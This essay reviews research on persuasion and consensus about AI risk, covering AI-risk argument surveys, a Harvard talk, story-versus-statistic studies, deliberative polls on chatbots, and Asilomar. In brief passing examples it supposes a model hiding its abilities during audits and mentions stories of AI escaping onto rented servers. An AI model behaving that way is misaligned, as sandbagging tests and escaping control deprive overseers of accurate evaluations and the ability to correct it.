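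Suppose a committee reads only the case for concern about AI, and its members all come to estimate the risk at about 15%. A week later, a lobbyist gives them the standard objections. Members who had moved because they knew of no objections will probably move back, while those who already knew them will keep their estimates, so the committee splits again. The agreement lasted only while the organiser controlled what members read. An organiser with the opposite view could have produced an equally fragile agreement at 2%.

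A commenter on the surveys proposed printing a reply after each counterargument, hoping this would cancel out the impression that any printed objection makes and leave the effect of the argument itself. The reply might instead reverse the effect again, since whoever speaks last has an advantage.

Some results of the largest survey raise doubts about how much the arguments mattered. One of the eleven was a dummy, which claimed to be about a threat to humanity but only said that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising estimates, so the estimates separated it from the real arguments a little better than the ratings did. With about 45 people per argument, neither ranking is reliable.

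The argument from expert opinion, that experts give substantial credence to human extinction ("e.g. 5%"), did worst of all. Before reading anything, participants had given a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%, so a commenter suggested that many of them lowered their estimates towards the experts' number. If so, a published probability can bring people's estimates closer together without giving them a reason to believe it.

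### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Unlike the survey participants, his audience heard both objections and his answers to them. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

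*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports surveys taken just before and just after the event. Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys in a way that allowed their responses to be matched.

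Fifty-four of the 89 participants stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down. With each range counted as its midpoint, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
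| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing about the arguments.)

Newcomers moved up most. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and the rest did not move. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate some of Kestin's questions, such as whether AI trained on human writing might understand human values unusually well. But two people are too few to establish a trend, and the experts' 4-point fall is about what would result if each of the two had dropped by one range.

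Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relationship to their familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, people more familiar with the subject tended to give lower estimates. The newcomers' mean had risen by 12 points and the experts' had fallen by 4, so the two groups had moved about 16 points apart. The audience as a whole was more worried and, on this measure, more divided.

The share agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority did rise, from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Few attendees disagreed beforehand, because they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey.

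The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the largest gains among those who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares interpret the combination of higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. It could equally be a sign that an hour with one persuasive speaker makes a question that still divides AI researchers feel easier.

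Several features of the survey could have exaggerated the shift. Some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and this group would include anyone who left early because the talk annoyed them. The organisers asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people who had changed their minds might have been more inclined to say they had known little.

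Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, but research on a persuasive book offers a rough comparison. *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* followed readers of *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a critical book about how Americans eat, and found that only some of their new attitudes lasted a year.

### Stories about the reader's own life

The Harvard pattern, in which newcomers change their views and well-informed people mostly don't, also appears in research on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in an imagined future. The system asks about their circumstances, writes an opening from their answers, and suggests short continuations as they type, which they can accept or ignore.

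The researchers tested the system in two experiments, neither of them about AI risk. One covered cuts to American science funding, with 1,007 people, and the other covered a cyberattack against satellites, with 894. In each, they randomly assigned people to write their own story with the system for six or seven minutes, to read an expert-written story on the subject, or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

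The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. With an advantage of 0.36, a randomly chosen person from the personal-story group would score higher than a randomly chosen reader of the expert's story about 60% of the time. With an advantage of 0.54, that would happen about 65% of the time.

| | Science funding | Satellite attack |
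|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

Satellites and science funding both came to feel much closer, but support for policy changed substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. People who knew more about science funding barely changed their policy views.

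AI risk is constantly in the news in late 2026, so it probably resembles science funding more than satellite security, especially for experts and officials who work on it. A vivid story might make the danger feel closer to them without changing what they support.

The details that made the stories vivid also gave readers something to reject. In the science story, people waited 14 months to see a specialist. That wait was the second most common reason participants gave both for the story working and for it failing. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters rated a detailed event as more likely than a plainer one, but evidently a detail can also reduce belief if it strikes readers as wrong. The 2027 date in *AI 2027* seems to have had both effects.

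Some people became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy, which was the theme of about 13% of the substantive complaints about the science story. A scenario about one family's ruin could similarly move officials without bringing them closer to agreeing on a law.

### How quickly stories and statistics fade

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions immediately, like almost everyone else in this field. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked again a day later. They told participants about three invented products, such as a restaurant, each with a number of positive and negative reviews. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly selected review was positive, and could win money for accuracy. With no other information, the right answer was 50%.

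For one product, participants received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they received a story, which was a single review describing the customer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin waits a long time for his food, eats stale fish and puts up with a rude waiter. For the third product, participants received no information.

| Average movement from 50% | Immediately | One day later |
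|---|---|---|
| After a statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points |
| After a story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points |

The statistics had slightly more influence at first but lost 73% of it in a day, while the stories lost about a third of theirs. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports almost the same figures, 73% and 32%. People correctly remembered what kind of information they had received, and whether it was good or bad, for 61% of the stories and 27% of the statistics. Only 7% could recall the exact statistic.

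Graeber and colleagues explain the gap by interference between memories. Similar memories make each other harder to recall, and a set of numbers is easier to confuse with other memories than Justin's waiter is. Their other experiments support this explanation. The gap widened as the number of products rose from one to three to six. Asking people to imagine a typical review alongside a statistic made the statistic more influential a day later, although it didn't affect their first answer.

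The same researchers note, in a column republished by the Japanese research institute RIETI, that stories lose their advantage when people hear many similar ones. Someone who has read five accounts of an AI escaping onto rented servers, for example, may not remember which was which. The researchers also advise using statistics when a decision is near and stories when there will be a delay. Even when there is a delay, officials can keep a table of probabilities and reread it on the morning of the vote.

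*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message and measured persuasion immediately and again 1 to 180 days later. All but two were about health. Stories were more persuasive by an average of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later. With a difference this small, a person given the story would be more persuaded than a person given the other message about 55% of the time.

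Oschatz and Marker conclude that both kinds of message fade at about the same rate, so the small advantage persists. One of their own results makes that less certain, because the advantage was about 0.002 smaller for each extra day before the follow-up. They call this close to zero, but over 100 days it adds up to 0.2, more than the whole advantage. With only 14 studies, this result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that the advantage disappears.

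The stories' advantage appeared in people's attitudes and intentions, and in their behaviour at the later date, but not clearly in their beliefs. If the same is true for AI risk, a story may be slightly better than an argument at building lasting agreement on policy, but perhaps no better at building lasting agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

Other reviews find an even smaller advantage or none. Xu (2023) combined 65 direct comparisons of stories and statistics, with 13,113 participants, and found no significant difference. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, surveyed 30 earlier reviews and found that stories generally persuade, but that the evidence is mixed when they are compared with statistics.

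*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved people by 0.27 standard deviations when researchers asked immediately and 0.20 when they asked more than a day later. Comparing these figures understates the fading, because they come largely from different studies. Almost every study that measured both found that the effect declined. In the 14 comparisons with a non-narrative message of equivalent content, Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference. They suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that more people are willing to watch them.

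### Stories that outlive their corrections

A lasting effect is not always desirable. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 people judged invented companies based on an analyst's recommendation, which sometimes came with a descriptive story. Participants then learned that some of the recommendations had been about a different company, so they should have returned to their initial judgments of those companies.

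After a bare recommendation, people's estimates stayed only about 1 point off. After a story, they stayed 4.2 points off, and people were more confident in these worse estimates. About a third of the stories' extra effect came from people who denied that the story had influenced them. Stories written in neutral terms had no such lasting effect.

This means that readers of AI scenarios may not fully adjust when the writers change their forecasts. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier again since publishing *AI 2027*, but a reader who remembers the gripping ending may stay as alarmed as they were at first. A group of such readers would still agree with each other, but only because none of them had taken in the new evidence. A sceptical official who remembers a vivid story about a failed prediction could be just as slow to adjust.

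### Experts and officials

Most of these results concern the public and may not carry over to experts. The evidence on how experts respond to AI risk arguments is very thin and comes mainly from the ten people at Harvard. It is consistent with the 2023 collaboration, in which the sceptics hardly changed their views. People who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, whatever its form. But experts can still be influenced by how a scenario is presented, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters were.

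*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, published in Policy Studies Journal, describes a large experiment on officials. With an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators about AI policy. They compared emails containing a story, expert information or background on the think tank.

Stories engaged the legislators' offices as much as expert information did, even on a subject as technical as AI. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) also reports that messages about ethical harm were as engaging as those about economic competitiveness, in both parties. Engagement is a limited measure, because an office can take an interest in an email without anyone there changing their mind, and two offices can take an interest for opposite reasons. The experiment suggests that an advocate seeking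 a first meeting could use either a story or expert information.

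## Deliberative polls and how long their effects last

Most people in the experiments on arguments and stories read one text alone for a few minutes. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, wanted to know what the public would think if it had much more time and heard both sides. In the late 1980s he developed the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of citizens before and after balanced briefings and moderated discussions. According to the website Democracy Technologies, organisers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it played a part in constitutional changes in Mongolia.

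Participants in a deliberative poll get a list of specific proposals, such as raising the American minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, with arguments for and against each one, rather than an abstract framework or a concrete scenario. Such a poll would ask Ruth and Omar each to rate compulsory audits of AI companies from 0 to 10, before and after discussing the arguments on both sides, but would not ask them how likely a catastrophe is. The method therefore measures agreement on policy much more directly than agreement on beliefs.

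### How the method works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe these steps:

1. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issues checks the briefing for accuracy and balance.
2. A polling organisation recruits a random sample of the public, and everyone answers a questionnaire before seeing any of the material.
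3. Participants meet, usually for a long weekend, in small groups that the organisers put together at random. Trained moderators hide their own views and make sure that each group covers the arguments on both sides.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other, and the panel answers them in front of all the participants.
5. Participants answer the first questionnaire again, in private.
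6. A control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions.

Organisers of deliberative polls never ask for a show of hands or a joint decision, whereas citizens' assemblies usually end with a recommendation. Any increase in agreement appears only in participants' private answers, so they have less reason to go along with the group. RAND's players, by contrast, speak in role and in front of colleagues.

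### America in One Room

The best-studied deliberative poll brought 523 registered American voters to Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. Another 844 people formed the control group. Participants met in groups of about 13 to consider 47 proposals on five issues, and rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had chosen the strongest possible positions at opposite ends of the scale, and most of each party leaned toward the end its strongest partisans had chosen. The parties ended the weekend closer together on 22 of the 26. The table averages the published figures.

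| Issue | Polarised proposals | Average gap between the parties before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The gap narrowed by a little under a quarter over the weekend, a large change compared with that in the eight-week forecasting collaboration on AI. The environmental proposals, most of them about climate change, moved least. Climate policy, like AI policy, depends on long-range forecasts, but six proposals are too few to show that this was the reason.

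The parties sometimes moved closer while shifting in the same direction. Before the weekend, 65% of Republicans wanted to reduce the number of refugees settling in the United States, and afterwards 34% did. Democrats also became more opposed to the reduction, but the gap shrank because Republicans moved further. On a plan to give every newborn child a government-funded bond, support fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans. The gap on rejoining a Pacific trade agreement narrowed only from 2.9 to 2.4 points, but the average Republican went from opposing it to supporting it. For a committee that has to vote, that change would matter more than the remaining gap.

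The control group's answers hardly changed, so the news and answering the same questions twice can explain little of the narrowing. Fishkin and colleagues also used the control group to estimate how the weekend changed people's feelings about the other party. On a scale of 0 to 100, Republican participants' rating of Democrats rose by 14.5 points, while the rating by Republicans in the control group fell by 0.4, so the estimated effect is 14.5 − (−0.4) = 14.9 points.

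People with the strongest views also moved, and on all 26 proposals the Democrats and Republicans who started at opposite ends of the scale ended closer together. Some of this would happen anyway, since a person who answers 10 can only stay there or come down, but on every proposal the movement was significantly greater than in the control group. This is encouraging because the most confident experts in the freight workshops changed their minds least.

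### Ten months later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of contacting both groups again in July 2020, in the weeks before the November presidential election, and after it. The researchers repeated the policy questions only in July.

To track overall positions, the researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). During the weekend, many people with conservative scores moved left and many with liberal scores moved right. By July they had moved a long way back toward their original positions. Some change from their original answers remained, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers compared participants with the control group over the same period.

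| | At the end of the weekend | Ten months to a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Views on the polarised proposals | Parties closer on 22 of 26 | Little or no lasting difference from the control group |
| Warmth towards the other party | Up 13 to 14 points | Largely reversed |
| Knowing which party controlled each house of Congress | No increase | Higher than in the control group |
| Believing one's own political opinions are worth listening to | Not the main test | Stronger than in the control group |
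| Following the election campaign | Not the main test | Closer than in the control group |

This is the clearest test of durable agreement in any of the cases so far, with hundreds of participants, a control group and a long delay, and the agreement on policy did not last. Conditions were harsh, since participants had gone home to a pandemic and what Fishkin and colleagues call an "extremely polarizing and nasty campaign". But agreement on AI would also have to last through elections and bad news.

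The weekend's political effects lasted longer. In October 2020 the participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, while the control group favored him by 3.8. About 91% of participants intended to vote, compared with 86% of the control group. The biggest differences were among people with moderate views, especially those without a college degree. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend produced a "civic awakening", in which people who had paid little attention to politics began to follow it and to vote according to their policy views.

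Fishkin and colleagues estimate that changes in policy views during the weekend raised the average participant's chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, which explains only part of the difference in voting. If the 24-point wider lead came entirely from people switching from Trump to Biden, about 12 in every 100 switched, and changes in policy views would account for about a sixth of the effect. The researchers found no sign that people dropping out of the surveys or reacting differently to the pandemic explained the rest. Greater engagement also doesn't show that participants agreed more.

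Fishkin argues that the fading doesn't matter for the method's main purpose, which is to advise decision-makers on what the public would want once people had considered the issue. Participants' answers are most useful while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. He and his colleagues concede that fading is a problem for the larger hope of making a whole society more deliberative. One proposal for doing this is Deliberation Day, a national holiday shortly before presidential elections for everyone to discuss the issues.

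This defence works when a decision comes soon after the poll, so an agency choosing between two draft rules next month could reasonably rely on the result. But it is a poor defence for an agreement that people must support for years, such as a treaty limiting AI development, because each government would have to renew the agreement against the same pressures that wore down the participants' views.

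### Deliberative polls on AI

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run several deliberative polls on AI, some of them with the companies that build it. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023 with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and 1,108 people in control groups. Participants discussed 38 proposals about chatbots over a weekend of video calls, in which software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet people to talk. For example, they considered whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot and whether people should be able to use one for a romantic relationship.

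| Share who thought AI had a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Opinion became more favorable in all four countries, but participants also became more aware of AI's faults. In Spain and the United States, the share agreeing that chatbots reproduce biases from their training data rose by more than 11 points. Views generally moved closer together between people who had used chatbots and people who had not. The countries deliberated separately in their own languages, and their views did not converge in the same way. Brazil was 27.8 points more positive than the United States before the weekend and 27.3 points after it.

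Discussion may not have caused all of the change in opinion. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by between 7 and 12 percentage points in each country, so some people probably changed their minds after trying a chatbot.

Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the company was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* describes another forum with Meta, held in October 2024, on how AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should personalise their behaviour and interact with people.

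Two more polls followed in late 2025. In October the lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about the proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people. The topics included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of companies that develop and use such systems, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Control groups of 273 and 67 people answered the same questions. Of the polls, this one came closest to the kind of choice that legislators face.

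In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined. Participants favored agents for routine, low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) also reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. *People Shaping AI*, an article from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, which houses the lab, expresses the hope that informed opinion of this kind can provide "durable steers" for the industry.

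Nobody seems to have questioned participants in the AI polls again months later to see whether the effects lasted, as researchers did after America in One Room. Opinions about AI agents could go out of date especially quickly, because the agents keep changing. The polls covered how chatbots and agents should behave and how companies should use automated decisions, but none asked citizens to weigh the risk of extinction or the case for an international pause. They therefore provide little evidence on whether the method could narrow the main dispute over AI risk.

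### Briefing or discussion

In 2002, Fishkin and several colleagues ran an experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, to test whether the briefing alone produces all the effects of a deliberative poll. If it did, organisers could post it to people and save the cost of a hotel. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) reports the results, and the research network J-PAL summarises the experiment in *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*.

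All 133 participants received a briefing on two local questions, the level of service at an airport and whether towns should share property tax revenue from new commercial developments. The researchers randomly assigned half of the groups to discuss the airport first and the other half tax sharing first. They surveyed everyone after the first session, when each person had read about both questions but discussed only one.

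People who discussed tax sharing changed their views on it dramatically, while those who only received the briefing did not. The airport discussion had a smaller effect, probably because the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Fishkin and colleagues say that a later experiment also found little or no change among people who received only information.

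The New Haven result is strong evidence that posting the briefing would not be enough, but it doesn't show which part of the meeting mattered. Each session combined a small-group discussion with answers from experts, and either could have produced most of the effect. Many participants may also have barely read the briefing before they arrived.

A more recent experiment replaced the group discussion with a chatbot. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans online for *DeliberationBench*, which used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the 2023 Meta forum. Three-quarters of the participants discussed some of the proposals with one of six AI models for about ten minutes. The others talked to a chatbot about travel.

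On average, the chatbot conversations moved opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale, but the chatbots did not narrow it (it grew by 0.03 points, which could easily be chance). The overall spread of opinions grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, but not significantly more than in the control group.

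Perhaps hearing good arguments is enough to shift the average person's opinion, while opponents have to meet for their views to move closer. But Hewitt and colleagues compared a weekend of deliberation with ten minutes of exposure to arguments, and the two groups of participants answered years apart, so other explanations are possible. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a briefing by how far it moves average opinion.

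### Can discussion make people more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often pushes groups towards extremes. If most members already lean one way, they mostly hear arguments for that side, and they also shift their views to fit in with the others. Research on motivated reasoning suggests a related problem: partisans accept arguments for their own side uncritically and look for flaws in opposing ones.

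Fishkin and colleagues reply that the design of a deliberative poll weakens these effects. Random assignment produces mixed groups, the briefing and the experts provide arguments for both sides, and private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. Participants also expect to give reasons for their views, which should make them care more about accuracy. The Dallas results support this, since the parties moved apart on only a few of the 26 polarised proposals and the shifts were small.

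The results were much weaker for the other 21 proposals in Dallas, where the parties moved significantly closer on only five. Fishkin and colleagues expect this pattern. They think deliberation works on partisan questions because people formed their views after hearing one side and first seriously consider the other during the weekend.

### Who writes the briefing

A biased briefing could produce agreement on whatever its writers wanted. Fishkin's main safeguard is the advisory committee, and the way opinions changed in Dallas is some evidence that it works. Participants moved left overall on four of the five issues but right on the economy, and Democrats abandoned some of their party's most ambitious spending ideas. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But people may not notice a subtle bias, and a briefing could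 be biased in different directions on different issues.

Balancing the material on each proposal doesn't settle who chooses the proposals, either. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the central question was how chatbots should engage with users. A campaigner against advanced AI would have preferred to ask whether companies should build it at all. A balanced committee couldn't correct for leaving that question off the agenda. Outsiders have begun to examine such projects. Malkin and Alnemr, in *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, look at the purpose, design and outcomes of those that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

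Another reason for caution about the evidence as a whole is that Fishkin's lab both runs and evaluates most of these polls. The control groups and published tables make the results easier to check, and his own team reported the fading, but replications by people with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

A briefing on AI risk would be especially hard to balance. If Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both sat on the committee, they would probably catch any obvious slant. They would still have to agree on how much space to give extinction compared with job losses or surveillance, which is part of what the camps in the AI debate disagree about.

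### Experts and officials with positions to defend

Unlike most citizens in a deliberative poll, the people whose agreement on AI risk matters most already know a lot about the proposals and have something to lose by changing their minds.

If deliberation works by introducing people to arguments they have never taken seriously, as Fishkin thinks it did in Dallas, experts should change their views less. That would fit the small shifts in the 2023 forecasting collaboration and the smaller effect of the airport discussion in New Haven.

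Members of Congress also have little opportunity to decide a question on its merits, which Fishkin and colleagues give as a reason for working with citizens. Members who stray from the party line face pressure from their leaders and the threat of a challenger at the next election. Private questionnaires help ordinary participants change their minds without embarrassment, but a legislator eventually has to vote in public.

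The strongest counterevidence is that people with extreme opinions changed their views in Dallas, and warmed most towards the other party. This suggests that strong views alone don't stop people from changing their minds. But an official may have spent years publicly defending a position, a commitment that a voter doesn't make by answering 10 on a questionnaire.

Fishkin's approach mostly avoids the problem by giving officials the considered judgement of citizens instead of asking officials to deliberate. In December 2025 his lab helped host a symposium on AI with 50 attendees, including Representatives Ro Khanna and Jay Obernolte. According to the Hoover Institution, Khanna stressed using AI to enhance workers' abilities instead of replacing them, while Obernolte stressed regulating through existing sectors instead of one central authority. The Hoover account includes no before-and-after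 measure of anyone's views.

In Colorado, interested parties also discussed the AI law that citizens had considered in the October 2025 poll. A policy working group whose members included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce unanimously backed a set of changes to the law, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The group contrasts with the poll because its members had positions to defend and reached agreement by negotiating over the wording of the law.

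## Negotiated agreements at Asilomar, Mont Fleur and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Colorado working group agreed on the wording of a law without having to agree on why it was right. Negotiators often settle for this kind of agreement. It may suit experts and officials better than trying to change each other's estimates, because nobody has to admit they were wrong.

Three groups facing an uncertain danger have left records of how they agreed on a shared text. Biologists at Asilomar in California sorted experiments into categories in 1975. South Africans at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, wrote four stories about their country's future in 1991 and 1992. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety have negotiated a series of statements, including a list of things no AI system should do.

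### Agreement without shared reasons

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) named this kind of bargain, in which people accept the same result, and perhaps some narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on the underlying principle. Someone who wants to protect a rare bird for its own sake can vote with someone who wants to protect it because tourists pay to see it. Sunstein observed that people in legal disputes who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular.

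Whereas participants in the 2023 forecasting collaboration tried to identify the premise that divided them, Sunstein's lawyers set such premises aside and look for a decision they can share. He saw this as a source of social stability and a way for people to show each other respect. At the start of *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a set of lectures on the idea, he quotes the argument that people who differ over ultimate ends often agree about secondary ones.

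People can also agree on an abstract phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, treats this as a second kind of incomplete agreement. Constitution-writers can all support "freedom of speech" and leave later generations to argue about particular cases. In much the same way, people can all support "safe AI" and still disagree about what counts as safe.

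In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy. Researchers seemed to be splitting into those who worried about present problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas suspected that people were exaggerating the split, but their proposal works even if it is real. The two groups could cooperate on selected policy projects that served both, while keeping their different outlooks. The 2025 joint essay by the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams is close to what Stix and Maas proposed.

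The obvious objection is that such agreements fail when a case depends on the reasons they leave out. Suppose Ruth and Omar both support compulsory audits of AI companies, Ruth because she fears losing control of AI and Omar because he thinks customers should know what they are buying. An auditor then reports that a new model sometimes hides its abilities during tests but has harmed nobody. Ruth thinks audits are meant to catch this and that the company must not release the model. Omar thinks the company has met its obligation once it publishes the report. Their law requires an audit but has no rule for what happens next.

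Courts partly solve this problem because a judge has to decide the next case and can fill the gap, but an agreement between rival companies or governments usually has no judge.

### How the biologists sorted their experiments

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another, and grow the result inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so some scientists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments and called for an international meeting. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg and his fellow organisers, describes that meeting, which ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 and drew about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, along with a few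 lawyers and more than a dozen journalists.

Nobody at Asilomar knew how dangerous the experiments were, since no one had yet fallen ill. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out a way to proceed despite this. Every experiment had to include containment, with its strength matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

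| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
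| Moderate | Random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds; genes from animal viruses | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from leaking out, and bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of all air and waste |
| Too dangerous for now | DNA from highly dangerous germs; genes for toxins; large batches that make harmful products | Postpone |

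The scientists ranked mammal DNA as riskier than frog DNA because they thought it was more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people, though they acknowledged that this was a guess. The scheme's advantage was that two people could disagree about where mouse DNA belonged and still agree on what a laboratory should do with anything ranked as moderate risk.

The precautions were physical containment, which kept organisms inside the room, and biological containment, which made sure that any that escaped would die. Biological containment probably did a lot to make agreement possible, because a small university laboratory that could not afford airlocks could still buy a crippled strain of bacteria.

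### The lawyers' evening

Many participants arrived impatient with the pause and wary of rules. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, wanted to resume work without formal restrictions. Another Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg, feared that any guidelines would become law. After two days of argument, the participants still had no text.

On the third evening the lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might treat a scientist whose organism made a technician or a neighbour ill. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a scientist who had ignored his own profession's precautions would struggle to show that he had. Damages could run to millions of dollars. Scientists and journalists who attended later recalled the talk as the moment the mood changed. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the next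 morning the participants voted on it section by section. Only a handful opposed it. They ran out of time for the draft's fifth section, so the organisers revised the text afterwards.

These are recollections, and nobody took a vote before the lawyers spoke, so it is impossible to say how many minds the lawyers changed. Participants also had other reasons to agree, since the pause would otherwise have continued, journalists were watching, and Congress might have written its own rules. But the accounts are plausible, and they describe a clear case of Sunstein's idea, in which some people seem to have voted for containment because they feared an epidemic and others because they feared a lawsuit.

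### From Asilomar to the 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement in several respects. For EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million carrying the new DNA could survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so at most about ten would survive a spill of that size.

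Institutions that took NIH money had to comply with its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. People who had not been at Asilomar were less convinced by the guidelines. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a board of local citizens reviewed the research and approved it with extra safeguards. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the field, none of which passed.

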